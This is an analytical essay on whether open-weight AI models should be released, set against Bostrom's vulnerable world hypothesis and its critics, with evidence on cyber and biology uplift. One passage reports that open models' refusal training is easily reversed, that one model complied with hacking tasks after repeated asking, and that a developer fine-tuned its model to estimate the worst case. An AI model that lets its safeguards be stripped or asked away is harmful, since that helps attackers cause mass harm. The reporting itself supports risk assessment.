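# Open AI models and the vulnerable world: spreading AI to prevent tyranny, or controlling it to prevent catastrophe

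## Open weights, central oversight and the two dangers

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone may download, run and modify. Several companies publish open-weight models that are months behind the best in the world, and most of the leading companies doing this are Chinese. Whether they should continue as the models improve is one of the more heated questions in AI policy. Defenders think AI will confer so much power that no government or company should have it to itself. Critics reply that such a powerful tool might also let a few people kill millions, and some conclude that only surveillance or central control could then keep a civilisation safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this last argument its standard form, which he called the vulnerable world hypothesis.

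A model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts those numbers, using an enormous quantity of text and other data, until the model's output is good. A fairly short program then does arithmetic with the weights and the user's request to produce an answer. Training accounts for nearly all the expense, while copying the weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it.

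Not everyone can run the largest open models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Even at half a byte each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary home computer, so running the model at a useful speed takes a rack of server chips. A great many people and organisations could still buy or rent one.

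The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines. Users of ChatGPT or Claude send requests over the internet, get answers back and never touch the file. The developer can watch those requests, refuse some of them, ban a user or switch the whole model off. (Journalists and officials often call open-weight models "open source", though the developers usually keep the training data and much of the training code to themselves.)

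### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

The dispute depends on three facts about released weights: nobody can recall them, users can train away the built-in safeguards, and nobody sees what a private copy is doing.

Both sides agree that a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public. Suppose a company learns a month after launch that its model is giving good advice on making nerve gas. If the model is closed, the company can withdraw it that afternoon. If the weights are public, the company can delete only its own copy, and every other copy will keep working. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open models, accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Dario Amodei, who runs the closed-model company Anthropic, wrote in his reply to the letter that released weights "cannot be withdrawn".

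Releasing a model's weights removes some safeguards and lets users undo others. Developers use programs to screen requests and answers, have staff look for suspicious accounts, and ban users, but these safeguards apply only when the model runs on the developer's servers. Developers also train their models to decline harmful requests, which changes the weights themselves. Anyone who can alter the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. In its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse.

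AISI needed little effort to get past safeguards in its own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but complied after testers asked again a few times. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to break into systems. Biology may be somewhat different, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, blocked some sensitive biological questions, though fewer than the American models it used for comparison. Researchers are working on safeguards that survive tampering.

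Privacy is a large part of the appeal of a downloaded copy. A hospital can run one on patient records without sending anything to a company abroad. AISI counts this among the benefits of open models, along with low cost, the freedom to adapt a model to a particular job, safety research that needs access to the weights, and the assurance that no supplier can change or discontinue a model that a user depends on. Users have that assurance because a release can't be reversed. But the same privacy protects somebody planning a crime, and it makes misuse hard to measure. A closed developer can count the accounts it bans for misuse, but nobody can produce such a count for copies running on private machines, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence of how common misuse is.

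### Two dangers and one question

Critics of open release mostly fear a mass-casualty attack, meaning a deliberate act by a person, group or state that kills very large numbers of people. Their usual example is an engineered epidemic. They also cite attacks on the computers that run power and water systems and hospitals, though these could kill far fewer people.

Many defenders of open release fear power concentration, in which a small group gains control over others that the rest of society can no longer check. The worst case is an entrenched tyranny, an oppressive regime that AI makes so secure it could last for generations or indefinitely. Past dictators depended on soldiers, clerks and informers who could desert them, but a ruler with sufficiently capable AI might not need these people.

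Many people fear both dangers. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, describes two "nightmare scenarios". In the first, an authoritarian government, and he mainly has the Chinese Communist Party in mind, uses AI to gain permanent military superiority or to severely repress its own people. In the second, somebody uses AI for a cyberattack or a biological attack. The signatories of the Nvidia letter worry about concentration in "a small number of closed models" and the few companies that supply them. People who want to prevent tyranny may therefore have different tyrants in mind, and a measure that restrains one may leave another unaffected or even help it.

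Critics propose some form of central oversight as a remedy, which here means any arrangement in which one authority, or a few acting together, can monitor or stop dangerous uses of AI. Such oversight ranges from mild rules, such as requiring a company to test a model before publishing it, to surveillance of everyone who owns a powerful computer.

Reducing one of the two dangers could increase the other. An authority that can find and stop every would-be poisoner has most of what it needs to find and stop its political opponents, and a government that cannot take a model away from dissidents cannot take it away from poisoners either. Whether there is a trade-off, and how bad it is, depends on how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, how much a downloaded model protects a citizen, and how far milder kinds of oversight would suffice.

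### How far open models trail closed ones

How far open models lag behind closed ones matters to both camps. The lag gives defenders who can use the best closed models time to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards, which helps if the main worry is attacks. But a long lag is a problem for those worried about tyranny, because an open model far behind the one a government uses is a poor counterweight to it.

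At the start of December 2026, open models were about three months behind closed ones in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) took open models' scores on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

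These lags do not shrink steadily. On the day their weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed frontier, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so the 64-day lag in early November had grown to 93 days a month later. The true lags are probably longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

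A general index is a loose guide to danger, though. AISI measures a more directly dangerous ability, breaking into computer systems, and in July 2026 it estimated that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate is a range because AISI ran two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing one skill such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. In the longer tests, a model has to attack a simulated company network, known as a cyber range, from start to finish without help. On these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

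AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and they lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected network. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underrated them. The open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model and $46 with GLM-5.2.

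Within weeks, Kimi K3 had again raised the capability of the best open models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison. One of its tests was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models, tested with their safeguards off, reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The gap was wider on a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The best closed models used about 20 of these flaws to take full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did not manage this with any of them.

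Two newer estimates of the lag differ slightly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the top open model on Epoch's own index of cyber ability, level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months before. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, puts a different open model in front and reports a somewhat shorter lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October and released as open weights in November, matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new cyber ranges with stronger security, a lag of four or five months. AISI judges that the gap has "broadly held" since July. Because the tests and leading models differ, an estimate of four to seven months is about as precise as the evidence allows.

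The danger can grow even if the gap between open and closed models stays the same. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat those jumps. By November anyone could download a model that performed about as well in these tests as a closed model newer than either of those two.

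### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 also set off the political quarrel that brought these issues to wide attention. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Within a day, K3 had displaced Anthropic's most advanced public model at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model. In Moonshot's own tests, it came ahead of some leading American models but behind Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Parts of the Trump administration had already considered several restrictions on Chinese models, including a trade blacklist for the laboratories and an order making American companies that hosted the models liable for breaches. Colleagues who feared for innovation had blocked all of these plans, but the balance was shifting with Kimi's rise, according to PPC Land,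 a trade news site summarising an Axios report of 20 July. White House officials accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, in this case Anthropic's best model, as TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported. China's Ministry of Commerce said the American charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin Global (2026).

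On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published their letter, which urged Washington to avoid premature restrictions and warned against leaving advanced AI in a few hands. Counts of its signatories differ because the list kept growing. The first version carried 25 names, without Google or OpenAI, which both joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. PPC Land counted 77 signatories a few days later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. Anthropic did not sign, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety as cover for its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation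 and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, and he doubted the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. By 29 July Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3, so Washington could still forbid American companies to use the model but could no longer take it out of circulation.

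## The vulnerable world hypothesis, premise by premise

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea or invention, and nobody can put one back, just as nobody can recall published model weights. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because nobody has chosen the balls with much care.

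The worry is older than the paper. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, cites an early version from Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords about the atomic bomb.

The bomb is also the main illustration in Bostrom's paper. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

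In that world, Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. A government that believed him might shut every university physics department, but the expelled physicists would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would discover the method independently. After a few cities were destroyed, the authorities might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for having the wrong materials. That is the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

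A rough calculation by the physicist Michael Nielsen suggests how lucky the real outcome was. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) estimates that a modern American thermonuclear bomb costs about $8,000 per kilotonne of explosive power, including development, while the same energy bought as wholesale electricity would cost about $50,000. The obstacle to cheap nuclear weapons was the difficulty of getting the material, not the energy, and nobody planned that difficulty.

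### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, Bostrom writes that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

Devastation here means the death of 15 per cent of humanity, a fall of more than half in world GDP for over a decade, or anything equally bad. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, and the two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the people alive at the time. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by at most 15 per cent and had largely recovered within a few years. Bostrom's threshold is still well below extinction, because he thinks a smaller catastrophe would justify drastic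 precautions.

The "semi-anarchic default condition" is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can punish a murderer, but they can't reliably stop every person or small group before the act. Second, global governance is weak, so countries often fail to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Most want money, status and comfort, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

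Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk that people set off by accident, for example if a particle-physics experiment turned the planet into an exotic form of matter. In Type-2a, powerful actors such as states can cause devastation and have strong incentives to do it, for example because whichever superpower launched its nuclear weapons first would survive. In Type-2b, many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up to devastation. His example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one.

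The type-1 vulnerability matters most for open AI models. It arises when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would be extremely likely to devastate civilisation with it. Whether AI models come close to this is an empirical question. Bostrom wrote before modern chatbots, and he mentions AI mainly as a possible cause of arms races and as a surveillance tool.

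The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to make and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom imagines "moderately easy nukes", where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotonnes. Rich terrorist organisations would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. One successful group would be enough to cause this catastrophe, and he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them.

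A weapon that destroys only one city at a time can also qualify, if it is so easy to make that hundreds of people do so independently. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any punishment. In a world of 8.2 billion, that would be over 8,000 people, many times the number of cities with a million inhabitants. He has no data for this figure and argues only that human character is so diverse that somebody will choose any given act, however self-defeating.

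### From the hypothesis to surveillance

The argument for policing and global governance can be written in six steps:

1. If people go on developing technology, they will at some point acquire a capability that makes devastation extremely likely in the semi-anarchic default condition.
2. To avoid devastation they must therefore stop developing technology, change people's motives, or greatly strengthen preventive policing, global governance or both.
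3. Stopping technological development altogether is neither realistic nor desirable.
4. Nobody knows how to change enough people's motives, and narrower measures such as secrecy and deterrence fail against some black balls.
5. Extremely effective preventive policing would contain individuals and small groups, while strong global governance would contain states and make every state do its share of the policing.
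6. Both would take years to build, and the warning might last only days.

Humanity therefore has a reason to build both in advance. Bostrom says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

### Why other remedies fall short

Bostrom uses "technology" so broadly that it includes scientific ideas and ways of organising people. Giving it up would mean stopping nearly all inventive work everywhere, and he regards the permanent stagnation that would follow as itself an existential catastrophe. But he favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and giving up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. These steps gain time, but they don't help in the long run if destruction permanently remains easier than defence.

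Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the next black ball will be. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, the true number may be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. The number of villains needed to devastate civilisation is also uncertain by several factors of ten.

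He gives no worked example, so suppose the residual has 8,000 members, and the number needed for devastation is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Halving the residual to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000. That range spans log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 factors of ten. The full range in which 8,000 members would be enough, from 1 to 8,000, spans log₁₀ 8,000, or about 3.9 factors of ten. The risk therefore falls by 0.3/3.9, or about 8 per cent. Halving a residual of a thousand would reduce the risk by 10 per cent, and halving one of a million would reduce it by 5 per cent.

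Changing motives does more good when few people have the dangerous power. At first, only experts in certain laboratories might be able to use a new biological technique, and screening them could delay misuse by several years. A handful of nuclear powers would also have less to fear from one another if they got on as well as Finland and Sweden do.

Bostrom finds similar gaps in the more specific remedies. Secrecy fails because secrets leak and other scientists rediscover them. Scientists who debated withholding some bird-flu results may only have drawn attention to them. Controlling materials works for plutonium but would not for a material as common as glass. Deterrence is useless against people who don't mind being caught. Caution in one laboratory achieves little if another is reckless. Studying what could go wrong may also give somebody the idea of doing it.

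Policing within each country would not stop a state from starting a war, and some states might refuse to watch their own citizens. Bostrom considers a biological black ball with which one person could kill billions. He compares a country that then declined to monitor its people, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that harbours pirates, but thinks it would be far more dangerous to its neighbours. The argument therefore leads to surveillance in every country, backed by some power able to impose it.

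### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates the extreme case with a "High-tech Panopticon", whose parts have deliberately Orwellian names. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a large monitoring station, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and other people watch the officers for abuse.

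According to Bostrom, if watching one person for a year cost about $140, watching everybody would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's population, the total would be about $1.15 trillion a year. The $140 is illustrative, and he does not work out what the tags, data links and officers would cost. He thinks that at this price the system would plausibly pay for itself through savings on ordinary crime. A cheaper version would tag only a long list of people of "heightened concern", but that would require knowing in advance who belonged on it.

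Bostrom uses the history of the Cold War to argue against waiting until a black ball appears before acting. Both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, and both could have greatly reduced the danger by scrapping most of their weapons, which together cost well over $10 trillion. Yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament. States need time to explain a proposal, negotiate it, overcome holdouts and set up institutions, and by the time the last country agrees, another may have changed its mind.

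A surveillance system also takes many years to build, but the warning could be very short. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper, and the following week a blogger explains how anybody could use the result for mass killing. The authorities might then have hours or days to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", with the risk that somebody uses the system to impose totalitarian rule. But he does not think it would necessarily make totalitarianism more likely overall, because a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic.

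This argument about timing depends on the assumption that the warning will be short. But he also says, when discussing the screening of laboratory staff, that a new technique might stay in expert hands for several years. A crash programme might then be quick enough, particularly if the police needed to watch only a few laboratories. Keeping a surveillance system on standby also carries a risk. To be useful within hours, the system would need its cameras in place, its software trained and its officers employed, so a government could misuse it just as quickly.

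### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He says almost nothing about their drawbacks until near the end of the paper, because he considers them well known. There he mentions despots who could protect themselves from rebellion, majorities who could impose their views on everyone, and a world government that might never allow a better alternative to be tried.

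The policing he has in mind also has a narrow purpose, which is to stop acts that nearly everybody condemns, such as destroying a city. His argument doesn't support using it to stop protests or tax evasion. He recommends starting with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous laboratory equipment and having a few monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own the machines. But he thinks such measures cover only some of the dangers, and he writes in his paper's summary that a general defence against black balls would need worldwide surveillance in real time. It's therefore understandable that some readers take him for an advocate of the panopticon, but they go too far.

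### Nielsen's friendly world

The simplest objection is that the urn may contain no black balls. Nielsen's version, the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume something like this without defending it. He did the same for a long time, but now has doubts.

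The two hypotheses could both be true. Nielsen writes of civilisation being extinguished, while Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity. A technology that made the death of two billion people nearly certain, but never threatened everybody, would leave the world friendly in Nielsen's sense and vulnerable in Bostrom's.

Survival so far is some evidence for a friendly world, since chemicals have been mixing in nature for billions of years without destroying the planet. But Nielsen points out that this mixing is random and has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, while a person who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire and have every reason to think their world is friendly.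 Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but he suggests that once they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, one of them could start a fire that spread across the whole surface.

Experiments may not be able to settle which hypothesis is true. Both concern all future technologies, and how dangerous a technology is depends on what else exists when it arrives. Nielsen notes that the threat from a germ depends on people's existing immunity, and that fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings. Even inventing a cheap way to end the world would not show that such an invention was inevitable. Evidence can still make a vulnerable world more or less plausible, and Nielsen thinks the discoveries of the past century have made it more plausible.

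### Are small groups becoming more destructive?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson accepts that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable now. He challenges the many people in the technology industry who say that guns, germs, aircraft and hacking already let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson had not seen a data series showing such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb. But a nuclear bomb was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

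This is a good reply to the claim that the danger is visibly rising. It is less informative about a discovery nobody has made yet, since a black ball might come without any earlier trend. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and knew explosives well, declared that the atomic bomb would never go off. Sandberg's observation also suggests watching for substitutes for large support teams. If needing such a team has held small groups back, the trend could change once something else does the team's work.

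Hanson also objects to Bostrom's method. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and Hanson suspects that extreme scenarios likewise make bad policy. A very unlikely catastrophe that calls for more government has to be weighed against equally unlikely ones that call for less, and nobody knows how to do this well. Bostrom could answer that he is presenting only one side of that comparison and says so. But that means his argument can't justify a panopticon by itself, however bad the catastrophe he describes.

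### Looking into the urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look like a lottery. He proposes looking inside the urn to find the black balls first. Researchers would map possible technologies and show which ones lead to which others, much like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. They could then mark the dangerous branches and steer away from them. He compares the task to repairing a car, where the tens of thousands of parts would overwhelm a driver, but a mechanic who understands how they fit together finds the fault quickly. Companies in aerospace, for example, already use forecasting methods of this kind on a small scale.

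Bostrom himself allows for some foresight, suggesting that we imagine the balls have different textures, which give a clue to their colours. The harder problem is that a map good enough to locate a black ball also helps others find it. Ćirković unintentionally gives an example when he defends his use of science fiction by noting that Szilard drew inspiration for the chain reaction from a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells predicted nuclear war. To show that mapping might be easier than it looks, Ćirković also lists famous failed predictions, such as Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, but these show equally well how often experts get the map wrong.

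A more optimistic version of the urn pairs every black ball with a white one that neutralises it, as a vaccine neutralises a virus. Drawing balls faster would then be safer, because the protective invention would more often arrive in time, but it would still have to be deployed. An attacker needs to use a new virus only once, while the vaccine has to be made, paid for and given to billions of people.

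### Surveillance and the apocalyptic residual

Ćirković also argues that totalitarianism helps to create the apocalyptic residual, which is not a fixed group. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a young astrophysicist, watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance slides towards totalitarianism, totalitarianism radicalises more people, and the world becomes more vulnerable, which seems to call for still more surveillance.

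A novel is weak evidence, and although Ćirković cites many scholars on the nihilism of totalitarian movements, he gives no figure for how many people oppression drives to want to destroy the world. The arithmetic behind Bostrom's 5 to 10 per cent also weakens Ćirković's argument. If halving the residual lowers the risk by about 8 per cent, doubling it raises the risk by about 8 per cent, so surveillance would have to radicalise a great many people to cancel out the protection it gave. But if the surveillance misses most plots, society gets the extra enemies and little protection. Ćirković offers his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that in an unlucky world something like the panopticon might be necessary.

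### States as the likelier destroyers

Critics also object that a world government meant to prevent devastation would be the institution most likely to cause it. By some estimates, the Mongol conquests killed more than a tenth of humanity. Roughly a fifth or more of Cambodians died in less than four years of Khmer Rouge rule. No small group has come close to either death toll. A world government with a panopticon would have no rival to restrain it, and its victims would have no foreign country to flee to. It would need to crush anyone who tried to dismantle the system, and it might suppress useful inventions that threatened its power. Bostrom suggests that it could also keep a nuclear arsenal in case somebody tried to break away.

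A government with the power to solve a problem also might not use it well. Many states could easily end wasteful farm subsidies but keep paying them because farmers lobby hard. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about a world government that decays or leads civilisation to suicide, and most of all about a competent one with bad values.

Bostrom anticipates part of this objection in his notes. He treats rulers who kill a large share of their own people as a special case of Type-2a vulnerability, and he sees that AI police and robot workers could remove the fear of revolt and economic collapse that now restrains them. He expects the same technologies to weaken the motive as well, because a ruler whom nobody could overthrow, in a country made rich by machines, would have less reason to kill. This is somewhat reassuring about rational rulers, but many of history's worst killings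 had ideological motives that neither safety nor wealth would have removed.

The crimes of past governments are an objection to the remedy, but they do not show that Type-1 vulnerabilities are impossible. If one person could kill billions, and no vaccine or other protection would work in time, that person would be just as dangerous whatever governments had done. Bostrom concedes in another note that stronger policing or global governance could in theory leave civilisation more vulnerable overall. Somebody can therefore believe in black balls and still oppose the panopticon, if they think its owners would be more likely to devastate civilisation than to save it.

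## Whether freely held AI models put mass killing within individual reach

An open-weight model could create one of Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerabilities only by helping the few people who want to devastate civilisation to make or use a weapon, since the model is not itself a weapon. For that to happen, somebody has to want to carry out such an attack, and the model has to give an unskilled person real help that still makes a difference in the practical work of the attack. Open release also has to add to what people can already get from closed models, older open models and the internet.

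Biological weapons are the main worry, because a contagious germ keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. There is more evidence about hacking, but hacking causes a different kind of harm, so the two need separate judgements.

### What a beginner learns from a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, says that AI models match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. One model outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at working out why a virology procedure had gone wrong.

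A model can score highly and still be of little help to beginners, who may ask the wrong questions or fail to notice a wrong answer. To test people directly, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices hard problems from eight sets of written and computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants worked either with the internet alone or with the internet and several leading models of mid-2025. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each.

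Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the models alone often outscored the novices using them, so a more practised user could probably have done better with them.

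### From the screen to the laboratory

Answering questions is a small part of making a biological weapon, and the best evidence on the practical part is much less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They could use a fully equipped laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A random half could consult the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters off, while the other half had only the internet. Participants received only safety training and, before the random split, some general lessons in using AI. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that resemble parts of producing a virus.

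Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the clearest case, growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, though even this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a hindrance, to 2.6.

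The trial's designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices can do in the laboratory, but only weak evidence that they made no difference.

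The problem was partly that the models often gave wrong answers on the task that needed genetic analysis. Text may also be a poor way to teach manual skill, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The participants were not expert users of AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to it never showed a model a picture of their work.

A real attacker would have a harder job in some ways, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps and did not require participants to combine them into a complete project. But an attacker could also take more than eight weeks and use newer models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two novice studies, concludes that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also describes AI systems that have planned and carried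 out physical experiments by themselves. If a lack of manual skill is the main obstacle, automated laboratories could remove it, although their operators would have a chance to notice what a customer was making.

Neither study tested trained biologists, who might gain most because they already have the manual skills and may lack only some specialised knowledge, which the models are good at supplying. Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about whether dangerous AI mainly helps novices or makes skilled people more efficient. They also disagree about how far the difficulty of getting equipment and regulated materials would stop a novice. Better experiments are hard to run because a realistic one could break national security law or the treaty that bans biological weapons.

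### What one more open model adds

Marginal risk is the extra risk from releasing a model, compared with what people can already do using existing models, the internet and other tools. A new model that explains a dangerous procedure adds almost no risk if an older open model explains it just as well. According to James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the idea is central to many analyses of open release, but analysts often struggle to agree on a baseline for the comparison.

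OpenAI relied on this reasoning when it published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imitated a well-equipped attacker by training the model further to make it as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. It might have been slightly more capable at biology than other open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests another open model already scored at or near the same level, so OpenAI thought the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open models could do.

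The same results look less comforting when gpt-oss is compared with closed models instead of open ones. Zhang recounts that the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on one test of practical biological knowledge. It added little because DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models were already available, but it would have added a lot if only guarded, closed models had been that good.

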